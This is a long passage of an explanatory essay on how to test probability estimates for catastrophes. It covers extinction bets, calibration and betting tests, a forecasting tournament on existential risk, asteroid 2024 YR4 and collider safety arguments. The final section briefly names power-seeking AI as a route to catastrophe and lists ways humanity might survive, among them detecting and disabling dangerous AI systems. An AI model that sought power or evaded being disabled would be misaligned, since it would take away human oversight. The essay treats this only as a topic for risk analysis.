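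They multiplied an existing estimate of when habitable planets form by this survival factor to get the formation dates that observers should expect to find for each value of τ. The time that intelligent life takes to evolve doesn't affect the result, because it reduces the number of observers on early and late planets in the same proportion. They then ran what amounts to a significance test. If τ is below 2.5 billion years, the probability that observers find themselves on a planet as young as ours is under 5%. Below 1.6 billion years it is under 1%, and below 1.1 billion it is under 0.1%. They concluded that such disasters strike a given place at most about once in a billion years.

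Survivors can apply this test because survivors on different planets would find different dates, but Thomas thinks it is unnecessary. He would use the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay directly. At the 5% level, this gives a τ of at least 4.5 billion years, a stronger bound than theirs.

The bound does extend to one human technology, particle accelerators. If accelerators could trigger a disaster, natural particle collisions would trigger it too, at least a thousand times as often according to a safety report that Tegmark and Bostrom cite. They therefore put the annual risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion.

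No comparable natural experiment exists for AI. Tegmark and Bostrom's list of cosmic disasters includes annihilation by a hostile race of space-colonising robots, so their bound covers machines that somebody else built. But they say that it does not in general cover dangers that become possible only once people have developed a technology. If advanced AI destroyed every civilisation within a century of its invention, it would do so on old and young planets alike, and people who had not yet built it would find the same planet formation dates as if it were harmless. The age of the Earth therefore can't help to test such a claim about AI.

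### Bets on the end of the world

Personal probabilities are supposed to show up in betting, but a person who makes an ordinary bet on extinction can never collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, avoided this problem by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, which Yudkowsky could use before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017).

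Caplan wins the bet if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, so he would win even if a catastrophe killed 99% of people. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI they control, but then nobody would be left to pay him.

The bet pays Caplan a real return of about 5.5% a year if the world survives, and he described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. If he could otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation, his $100 would grow to $129 by 2030, so the bet has a higher expected payoff if he puts the probability of losing below about 35%. Caplan calls Yudkowsky's fear fanciful, but someone who put the risk at 30% could have made the same bet for profit.

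We can infer even less from Yudkowsky's side of the bet. Someone betting only for the money would take it only if he put the probability above 35%, but Yudkowsky commented under the post that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the facts. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted to use Caplan's record to favour the world's survival. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from a loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the end of the world either. He thought the bet was valuable because it got two prominent people to go on record. Other readers pointed out that it also depends on both sides remembering to settle and on Yudkowsky being able to pay.

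If Caplan wins in 2030, that outcome will have been only about 1.5 times as likely under a probability of catastrophe near zero as under one of 35%. A rule could use the outcome to reject a stated probability above 95%, but neither man had to state one that high to accept the terms.

The stakes and dates in later bets are a little more informative. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colburn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Because the money doubles in under four years, the break-even probability of extinction is about 46%. If Colburn cares only about the money, he therefore thinks extinction within four years is nearly as likely as not. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, which spells his name differently, reports that he puts the chance of doom at about 90% if human-level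 AI arrives, and expects it within five years. His opponent puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. Even if the true risk were 100,000 times higher, the opponent would still expect to profit on terms like Caplan's.

Caplan thinks people who fear AI doom should borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and adds that he has never met one who does. This is a fair challenge to someone who puts the chance of doom by 2030 at 90% and cares mostly about spending. It is a weak challenge to someone who puts it at 10% by 2100, because they will almost certainly have to repay the loan.

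Scores for forecasters fail in a similar way. A common score gives a forecaster who reports probability p a penalty of p² if the event doesn't happen and (1 − p)² if it does. She minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. If she believes 10%, her expected penalty is 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting zero. But if the event is extinction, nobody will be left to apply the second penalty. Her expected penalty is then 0.009 for reporting 10% and nothing for reporting zero, so the score rewards her for saying that there is no danger.

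Some questions on prediction sites exclude the case in which everyone dies. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* asks whether Yudkowsky will admit that he was wrong, and it has no result if every human dies within 24 months of the automation. Bets on outcomes short of extinction can use an ordinary judge. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes one such bet. Karnofsky suspects that AI will transform the world economy for better or worse, and he wins $5,000 if the economy has changed dramatically enough by the end of 2044. Caplan judges the result, so he has to be alive and able to look up the figures.

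## Testing the forecaster instead of the single forecast

A forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance by 2100 has usually forecast other things too, such as elections, wars and the test scores of next year's AI models. Those forecasts can be checked within a few years, and people will be around to check them. We can therefore apply the rejection rule to the forecaster instead of the single forecast. If her other forecasts fail badly enough, we stop treating her as a source of probabilities, and her reputation no longer supports the 10%. The number might still be right, but we would need another reason to believe it.

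We can test a method in the same way, such as a statistical model or a procedure for averaging experts' opinions. In both cases, the test is evidence about the 10% forecast only if the same skill produced that forecast and the others. For example, a meteorologist's excellent record of forecasting rain is no reason to trust her forecasts about AI.

### Calibration without identical trials

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives 10% happen about one time in ten, the events she gives 70% happen about seven times in ten, and so on. Suppose she has given 10% to each of 100 independent events. If all 100 probabilities are correct, there is about a 95.6% chance that between 5 and 16 of the events will happen, so a rule that rejects her for any other count has a significance level of about 4.4%. The events can be one-time events of different kinds, such as a coup and a merger, as long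 as she gave each of them 10%.

Real events are rarely independent, and forecasters rarely give the same probability a hundred times, but Dawid proved a result that requires neither. The forecaster answers questions in sequence and sees each outcome before she gives her next probability. Her own beliefs then imply, with probability one, that the difference between the average of her forecasts and the proportion of events that happen will shrink toward zero as the list grows. She can't object that the questions had nothing in common, because the result doesn't assume that they do.

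For a finite list, we can estimate how large a gap to tolerate by adding up p(1 − p) for every forecast p and taking the square root. With 100 questions and forecasts that average 40%, the result is at most 4.9. If 55 of the events happen instead of the expected 40, the gap of 15 is about three times that, and a rule at the 1% level would reject the forecaster.

A forecaster can be right on average and still miss a pattern in the outcomes. In Dawid's example, the outcomes alternate between yes and no, and a forecaster who says 50% every time passes the test. Dawid therefore also compares forecasts with outcomes on parts of the list, selected by a rule that uses only earlier answers. The forecaster who always says 50% fails on the questions that come right after a yes, because the answer to those is always no. In the most demanding version, a forecaster has to pass for every selection rule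 that a computer could follow, though only an infinite list could settle whether she does.

Passing these tests doesn't make a forecaster's probability for a particular event the only correct one. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. One forecaster, who knows only the climate, says 30% every day. Another has a barometer and says 60% on five of the days, including the three wet ones, and 0% on the other five. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they disagree every day. Dawid showed that two computable methods using the same information must eventually agree if both pass all his tests on the same data, but methods with different information need not. Someone who has read a laboratory's internal safety reports and someone who has not could therefore both be calibrated and give very different probabilities of AI catastrophe.

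### Scoring rules and rare events

The Brier score can distinguish the two weather forecasters. It penalizes a forecast of p by p² if the event doesn't happen and (1 − p)² if it does, so lower is better. It rewards honest reports when someone is left to apply it. Over the ten days, the forecaster who always says 30% has an average penalty of 0.21, and the one with the barometer has 0.12.

Scores are useful mainly for comparing people who answered the same questions, because a penalty of 0.21 might be excellent for forecasts of coups and poor for forecasts of sunrises. A score alone therefore can't determine when to reject a forecaster. Dawid likewise distinguishes comparing a forecaster with a rival from checking her forecasts against what happened.

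The Brier score also barely penalizes the errors that matter most for catastrophes. On average, a forecaster who gives probability p to an event with a true probability of q gets a penalty (p − q)² larger than if they had given q. Saying one in a million when the truth is 1% therefore adds almost exactly the same penalty as saying 51% when the truth is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, the extra penalty for the first error is about 400 times that for the second.

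We can catch a forecaster who habitually gives probabilities that are far too low by checking her forecasts of many different improbable events. Suppose she says one in a million for each of 300 independent events that really have a 1% chance. The chance that at least one happens is about 95%. If her figures were right, it would be only 0.03%, so a rule would reject her forecasts if any of the events happened. Someone has to write down the 300 questions beforehand, and few people have answered that many questions about rare disasters.

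### Betting against the forecaster

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proposed a test in which a sceptic bets against the forecaster. The sceptic starts with 1 unit of money. Before each outcome is known, the forecaster states a probability, and the sceptic may buy or sell tickets on the event at that price, in any quantity, as long as she can never lose more than she has. If the probabilities are right, she is unlikely to get rich, as with the bet on twenty heads in a row. Dawid describes the strict version, which discredits the forecaster only if the sceptic's money grows without limit.

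Shafer and Vovk have developed Ville's idea into a general method that works with finite amounts, called testing by betting. If the sceptic ever turns her 1 unit into 20, we reject the forecaster at the 5% level. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, the bets are fair, and the sceptic's expected wealth is still 1 unit whenever she decides to stop. Her chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%. If it were higher, she could stop as soon as she got there, and her expected wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1.

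Suppose the forecaster says 10% for every question on a list and the sceptic thinks 30% is more accurate. On each question, she spends 22% of her money on tickets that cost 10 cents and pay $1 if the event happens. Her money triples if it happens and falls to 78% of what it was if it doesn't. These multipliers, 3 and 0.78, are the likelihood ratios of her forecast to the forecaster's. If she starts with $1 and six of the first twenty events happen, she has about $21.60, and the rule rejects the forecaster.

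The sceptic can also stop whenever she likes, because Ville's bound holds no matter when she stops. In an ordinary significance test, the statistician fixes the number of observations in advance. If she instead keeps looking and stops at the first bad result, she will reject true claims more often than the stated 5%. The sceptic can also add new kinds of question as they come up and change how she bets.

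For the catastrophe alone, the betting test gives the same result as the simple 5% rule. A sceptic who stakes all her money on an event forecast at 10% can multiply it by ten at most, short of the factor of 20 needed for rejection. But winnings from earlier questions carry over. If she had already doubled her money on the forecaster's other predictions, a catastrophe would bring her to 20 times her starting money. That would be enough to reject the forecaster, although neither the earlier record nor the catastrophe would be enough alone.

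The sceptic can test the forecaster before the catastrophe happens. A coherent forecaster who says 2% today must expect her future figure, averaged over what she might learn, to be 2% as well. Suppose the sceptic spends $1 on fifty tickets at 2 cents each, and each ticket pays $1 if the catastrophe happens. If the forecaster later says 40%, the sceptic can sell the tickets back to her for $20, and the rule rejects the forecaster at the 5% level. A coherent forecaster who starts at 2% should have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 40%. Because the sceptic is paid before the catastrophe, the test works even for extinction, when nobody could collect on a winning ticket. But it compares the forecaster only with her later self, so somebody who never changes her number will always pass.

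### How to pass without knowing anything

In 1998 the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a person who knows nothing about the subject can pass the calibration test. She needs a random device, such as a die, to help choose her forecasts, but with it she can be calibrated in the long run with probability one, whatever the outcomes. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) calls a test manipulable if somebody can pass it this way. It reports that every test that uses only the forecasts a person actually made and what then happened is manipulable, including the betting test.

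A forecaster who knows how the sceptic decides can pass the betting test without her learning anything about the event. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the event happens. The sceptic will buy if the price is close to zero and sell if it is close to $1, so she must switch somewhere in between. If she switches gradually, there is a price at which she doesn't bet, and the forecaster names that one. If she buys at 49 cents and sells at 51, the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between those two prices. She then gains an average of one cent per ticket whether or not the event happens, and the forecaster can shrink this gain by choosing two prices that are closer together.

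Popper's own criterion fails in the same way. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni 2008, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011) gives an example in which Alice wants to know what colours of ball are in an urn, and Bob claims to have looked inside. Following Popper, she insists that he name at least one colour as impossible. Suppose there are 100 possible colours, and Alice pays Bob $2 for his theory but fines him $100 if she draws the colour he ruled out. If Bob has never seen the urn, he can pick a colour at random. Whatever ball Alice draws, there is only a 1% chance that he ruled out its colour, so he makes $1 on average.

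If Alice raised the fine to $300, ignorant Bob would refuse the contract, but an honest expert might refuse it too. An expert who has looked and found all 100 colours equally common also has a 1% chance of being wrong about whichever colour he rules out. So a fraud would also accept any contract that every honest expert would accept.

The result extends to predictions about an endless series of events. Bob could forecast a fair coin but rule out one randomly chosen pattern for the first ten tosses, another for the next eleven, another for the next twelve, and so on. Seeing any forbidden pattern would refute him, so his theory meets Popper's standard of falsifiability. The chance that a forbidden pattern ever appears is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 and so on, or about 0.2%.

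These theorems depend mainly on two conditions. The forecaster knows the test in advance, and the test must pass anyone who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that under these conditions, no test can reliably expose an uninformed forecaster if Alice must reach a verdict by a fixed date.

Some tests escape if Alice gives up one of the conditions or asks for more:

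- Alice can limit the theories she will consider. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) does this for theories in which the order of the results makes no difference, as with tosses of one coin. The price is that she may dismiss the truth without a hearing.
- With unlimited data, she can demand the whole theory at the start, including the forecasts Bob would have made after events that never happened. Olszewski and Sandroni's test works like this. It guarantees that some sequences of results will expose any random method, but it doesn't say how likely those sequences are, and they could be very unlikely.
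- Experts may be able to find out more. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) show that falsifiability can identify worthless theories if informed experts can gather additional information. In the urn example, an expert who could go back and find a colour that really was missing would accept the $300 fine, and ignorant Bob would not.

I know of no reason to suspect that people who publish probabilities of AI catastrophe choose their other forecasts by tossing coins.

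Theorems about calibration tests matter here because they show that a forecaster could pass such a test without knowing anything about the events she forecasts. She could then give AI catastrophe any probability, whether 0.001% or 90%, without affecting her record.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Even if forecasters are honest, their skill at near-term questions may not carry over to rare and distant events. Even for ordinary events, it can take a very long time to tell two good forecasters apart. Suppose one gives the favourite in every US presidential election a 70% chance, another says 60%, and the true chance is 70%. A sceptic who bets on the first forecaster's figures against the second's would need, on average, about 140 elections, or more than 550 years, to turn $1 into $20.

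Forecasters of human extinction have less evidence to work with. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. They proposed supplementing accuracy scores with other measures of judgment.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts in fields such as AI, biological threats and nuclear war, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods, usually up to two years. They worked alone at first and then in teams, exchanging written arguments, and could win money for persuading others. Nobody could score the distant questions in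 time, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and its later posts give these median estimates for events by 2100:

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
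| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

On AI, the experts' probability was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this lack of convergence puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians do. They think it is easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they run little risk of being embarrassed by the facts.

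The two groups also differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of a question could also change the estimates. When the organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5% if people answered in percentages and one in 15 million if they answered in odds. Experts who had already thought about the subject were probably less affected by wording, but the organisers did not test this.

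### The first 38 answers

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and much more accurate than members of the public. Neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions asked about improbable events that did not occur, so anyone who habitually said "no" would also have looked skilful.

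Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The institute looked at three benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and at when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across all four outcomes, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

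At the 5% level, a rule would reject the superforecasters' figure for the Olympiad and keep the experts'. If we multiply the probabilities for all four outcomes, the results were about 65 times more probable on the experts' forecasts. That ratio isn't a fair basis for the betting test, although it looks more than large enough. The same burst of AI progress lies behind all four outcomes, so they are not independent, and nobody asked the superforecasters to revise their later forecasts after seeing the earlier results. The four questions also come from a larger set, in which the experts did worse on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Their median forecast for 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, against the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. The experts had expected faster progress in both fields, and were closer to the truth only on AI.

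The institute also checked whether the participants who did best on the 38 questions held different views about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the record so far doesn't favour either side of the argument about AI. We can't yet test whether short-range skill carries over to distant questions, because we don't know the answers to the distant ones.

More questions of this kind may not help much, because Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. If two camps give an event the same probability, the outcome has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't favour either. The camps do differ on some of the questions due to be answered in 2030. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters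 gave 1%. If he does, that will favour the experts by a factor of nine on the arrival of the technology, which is an earlier step than catastrophe.

The institute also announced plans for a panel of experts who would repeatedly forecast AI progress. Their record would be only indirect evidence about catastrophe. If AI keeps advancing faster than expected, a forecaster whose low probability of catastrophe depends on slow progress should reconsider it, but one who expects fast progress and harmless AI would have no reason to.

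### Yes-or-no questions and extreme events

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, doubts that such tournaments measure the right thing. He criticizes the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments for decades and helped to design this one. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) distinguish the probability that a loss exceeds some threshold, which is all that tournaments score, from the expected loss beyond it.

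Suppose two models both give a 5% chance of a war that kills more than a million people, and in both, the probability of exceeding a given death toll falls as a power of that toll. If the power is 2, the average toll of wars above the threshold is 2 million. If it is 1.1, the average is 11 million. If it is 1 or less, the average is infinite, although in reality the size of the population limits the toll. A forecast of 5% can therefore be exactly right without showing which of these cases is true. Taleb and colleagues put the power well below 1 for both pandemics and wars. With a power that low, small errors in the probability can correspond to enormous errors in the size of the event.

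Taleb's paper reports a reply by Tetlock and two colleagues to an earlier version of this argument. They call the choice between yes-or-no probabilities and full distributions a false dichotomy, and maintain that tournament forecasts can provide information about extreme risks. That seems right, since organizers can ask forecasters about at least a million deaths, then ten million, then a hundred million, and the answers trace out the distribution. But the answers are harder to check at higher thresholds, because fewer events could show a forecaster to be wrong.

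They also challenged Taleb to publish the record of his own investment strategy, which is meant to pay off in market crashes. He answered that a single track record proves nothing, and that trading records can hide the risk of extreme losses. His paper adds that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable in 2008. The record of a forecaster who has given low probabilities to disasters through ten years without one can be similarly misleading.

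Taleb's distinction matters less for extinction than for catastrophes with survivors. Extinction always kills everyone, so once we have its probability there is no distribution of losses to estimate. But two forecasters can both give a "catastrophe" a 9% probability while one is thinking of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and the other of one that kills nearly everyone.

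## Testing the model or the earlier steps behind the number

When we can't check a probability against the event itself, we can still learn something about it from the forecaster's record on other questions. If someone calculated the probability from a theory, we may also be able to test some of the theory's other predictions long before the catastrophe. If they turn out to be false, the theory fails and the probability loses its support, though it could still be right by luck.

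### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting the Earth

On 27 December 2024, a survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, and monitoring centres soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* puts its width at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to severely damage a region but not the whole world. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the probability of an impact reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The probability fell to 1.5% after a night of new observations, to 0.28% after another, and to 0.004% by the end of the month.

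The fall is no reason to think that 3.1% was wrong, because anyone who believed that figure on 18 February should have given a 96.9% chance that further observations would bring it down to about zero. The earlier rise was no sign of a mistake either. Astronomers fit an orbit to measurements of an asteroid's position against the stars, but each measurement has an error, so a range of orbits fits. The impact probability is the share of that range that hits the Earth. As ESA (2025) explained when its own figure reached 2.8%, the range shrinks as observations accumulate, so the Earth fills more of it and the probability rises for as long as the Earth stays inside the range.

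Anyone can check the published probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032. By mid-2025 astronomers had ruled out an impact with the Earth that year but put the chance of a lunar impact at 4%. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures behind this estimate. On one axis of a plane through the Earth, the asteroid's predicted position was −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon if its true position was between −260,500 and −257,870 km. About 4% of a normal curve with that mean and standard deviation lies in that range.

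In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again, and the estimate became −280,610 km, with a standard deviation of 720 km. The nearest edge of the strip is now 28 standard deviations away. If the new estimate had fallen in the middle of the strip, the same calculation would have given a 93% chance of an impact. Observations nearly seven years before the date could therefore largely settle whether the asteroid would hit.

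They could also have learned that their model was wrong. The telescope found the asteroid half a standard deviation from its predicted place in the sky. If it had been ten standard deviations away, a rule at any ordinary significance level would have rejected the orbit, the error estimates or both. One observation can test the model this way because the asteroid could have been in many places and the model allowed only a few, whereas a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. As a check on the measurements, three teams analysed the images separately, and their results agreed to within about 0.05 arcseconds.

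Astronomers have tested the same method on asteroids that did hit the Earth. By August 2026 they had discovered twelve of these before impact, all less than 10 metres wide. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. III*, recomputed the impact times from the catalogued orbits. The computed times differed from the observed ones by about 8 minutes on average for eleven of the asteroids and by 10.3 minutes for the twelfth. These calculations were made after the fact and cover only about 17 hours of flight on average, so they test short-range prediction. The comet Shoemaker–Levy 9, which hit Jupiter in pieces in 1994, provides a longer test. Over an average of 73 days, the computed times for 19 of 21 fragments matched the published ones to within 20 to 26 minutes. For one of the other two, the computed time was more than a century off, which Cheng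 and Scolnic consider a likely anomaly.

Predictions of asteroid impacts get less reliable for later dates, even though the theory of gravity stays the same, because small errors in an asteroid's starting position grow each time it passes a planet. Cheng and Scolnic's calculation has a small asteroid, 2022 KG1, hitting the Earth in about 260 years, but they don't believe this result because astronomers had observed the asteroid for only seven days.

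Models of how often asteroids strike are much less accurate than models of a single asteroid's path. For objects wider than 10 metres, the rate of impacts on the Earth inferred from observation is between 2.2 and 21 times the rate the models predict, and across the planets and the Moon the disagreement reaches a factor of about 200. If an astronomer gave a 3% probability that a named asteroid will hit the Earth and a 3% probability that some unknown asteroid will hit it within a given period, only the first would come from a model with a good record.

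Our confidence in the 3% comes from the tests of the model, and the impacts that didn't happen add little to it. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) note in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that the much larger asteroid Apophis reached almost 3% in 2004, until astronomers found it in images taken three months before its discovery and ruled out the impact. Apophis and 2024 YR4 therefore both reached about 3% and then missed. The probability of two misses was 94% if both figures were right, but it would still have been 81% if both should have been 10%.

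### The collider that might destroy the Earth

Physicists have also calculated the probability that a particle accelerator will destroy the planet. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reviews these calculations. People had worried about vacuum decay, black holes, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth's atomic nuclei into more of itself.

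The main reassurance about accelerators is Hut and Rees's argument that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays. A rejection rule needs a long series of trials, but cosmic ray collisions differ from those in an accelerator. A cosmic ray usually hits something nearly at rest, so whatever it creates flies away at great speed and has little time to interact with anything. When two beams meet head-on in an accelerator, the product may be moving much more slowly. The Moon's survival can't show that this difference doesn't matter, however many cosmic rays have hit it, just as failures of uncrewed rockets could not persuade NASA's managers about the risk of crewed ones.

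In 1999 the physicists Dar, De Rújula and colleagues dealt with the problem for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any strange matter created in these collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them. From the rate at which stars explode, the physicists calculated that the collider had less than a two-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in each year of operation.

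Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, there would be a 0.3% chance of at least one, about 1.5 million times the argument's own figure. The argument also relied on assumptions about strange matter, which nobody had seen and whose stability and charge differ widely from model to model. Predictions based on the orbit of 2024 YR4 could have failed but had come true. The physicists' calculation had very little support of this kind.

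Giddings and Mangano's 2008 safety case for the larger collider at CERN in Geneva was better protected against a wrong assumption. They argued that several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay at once. If that is wrong, a stable black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably keep its electric charge, so matter would slow it down and trap it, and the Earth's survival would again count as evidence. If that is wrong too, black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, yet astronomers can see old ones. The last argument is the most persuasive because observations of stars could have contradicted it.

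### Adding the chance that the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*, whereas the public wants the probability of catastrophe. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the two are related by

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose a report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a probability of one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the reader's overall probability, and the possibility that the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. It would be almost the same if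 the report had given a probability of zero.

The formula also includes the rival claim that a rejection rule needs, that the argument was flawed. If the catastrophe happened and left survivors, it would be a million times more probable if the argument was flawed than if it was sound. The odds that the argument was flawed would rise from about 1:1,000 to about 1,000:1. The survivors would be right to blame the argument rather than conclude that a one in a billion event had occurred.

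The chance that the report contains a serious mistake is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they scrutinized all papers as closely as those in the leading journals, and journals retract only some of the papers with serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues sort mistakes by whether they lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old because physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity, which heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric ones.

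The same correction applies to the asteroid. Taken literally, a gap of 28 standard deviations puts the probability of a lunar impact below one in 10^170, which nobody should believe. Any remaining chance comes from the second term, for example from a bug in software that everybody uses. If such a mistake had a one in a million chance, and the old 4% applied in that case, the probability of impact would be four in a hundred million.

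The weak point of the formula is P(X given not-A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound. For the collider, Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it. Any value is another stated probability for a single event, with no theory behind it, and only the catastrophe could show that it was far too low. This matters less when the original estimate is very low, because almost any value of P(X given not-A) then raises the answer.

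The chance that the model is wrong matters a good deal for AI. Ord and colleagues say that correcting for this chance barely changes a moderately high probability, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%, but they assume that the argument is very probably sound. Suppose an analyst's model gives AI catastrophe a 10% probability, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is badly wrong. Her overall probability is then anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how likely she thinks catastrophe is if the model is wrong.

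Their first practical advice is to check whether a risk model predicts the right number of smaller, more common disasters. Current models of asteroid impact rates fail this check. To be checked this way, a model of AI catastrophe would have to predict how often AI systems cause lesser harms, and few people who give a probability of catastrophe also give that rate.

### Precursors

Another option is to test an earlier step. A precursor is an observable event, E, that is supposed to make the catastrophe, D, more or less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives E a probability of 0.6 by 2035. She gives D a probability of 0.48 if E happens and 0.03 if it doesn't. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then

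0.6 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.288 + 0.012 = 0.30.

If 2035 passes without E, her figure drops from 30% to 3%, as she said it would. This doesn't refute her, because she gave that outcome a probability of 0.4, so no ordinary rule would reject her forecast. The 0.48 and the 0.03 remain untested, and someone who put the danger at 3% all along can claim at most to have been right about E.

Now suppose she had given E a probability of 0.97, which makes her overall probability about 47%. The absence of E then had a probability of 3%, so a rule at the 5% level rejects her claim about E, and with it the 47% she calculated from that claim. Her conditional figures are still untested, so she could say that the danger is now 3%, as they imply. But if the same theory of AI produced both the 0.97 and the 0.03 for catastrophe without E, she has just learned that the theory is unreliable and needs a new reason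 for the 0.03.

A precursor can also help two people who disagree, though less often than one might hope. Suppose a sceptic agrees that E has a probability of 0.6 but gives catastrophe 2% whether or not E happens. The first forecaster says 30%, so the gap between them is 28 percentage points. The gap grows to 46 points if E happens and shrinks to 1 if it doesn't. Weighted by the probability of E, the average is 0.6 × 46 + 0.4 × 1 = 28. Coherent forecasters can't expect their own figures to rise or fall on average, so two who agree on the probability of E can't expect the gap between them to change on average either, as long as the same person has the higher figure whether or not E happens.

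E is a better test if they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose the sceptic gives E only 5%, and gives catastrophe 20% if E happens and 1% if it doesn't, so his overall probability is still about 2%. The gap between their probabilities of catastrophe will then be 28 points if E happens and 2 points if it doesn't. She expects the gap to shrink to about 18 points on average and he expects about 3, because each expects the other's estimate to move towards their own. The outcome is also evidence about which of them understands AI better. If E happens, the likelihood ratio is 12 in her favour, and if it doesn't, it is about 2.4 in his.

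The Forecasting Research Institute has applied this idea to AI with conditional trees, in which forecasters state the probabilities of earlier events and how each event would change their probability of catastrophe. It has also studied why forecasters disagree about AI risk by looking for events that would narrow the disagreement. A tree records what people say they would conclude from an event, so others can notice if they later change their minds, but its conditional probabilities are as untested as the forecaster's 0.48.

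### Chains of premises and survival stories

Some writers break the whole path to catastrophe into steps and multiply. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith sets out a series of premises that together lead to catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways:

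- scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us;
- people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to.

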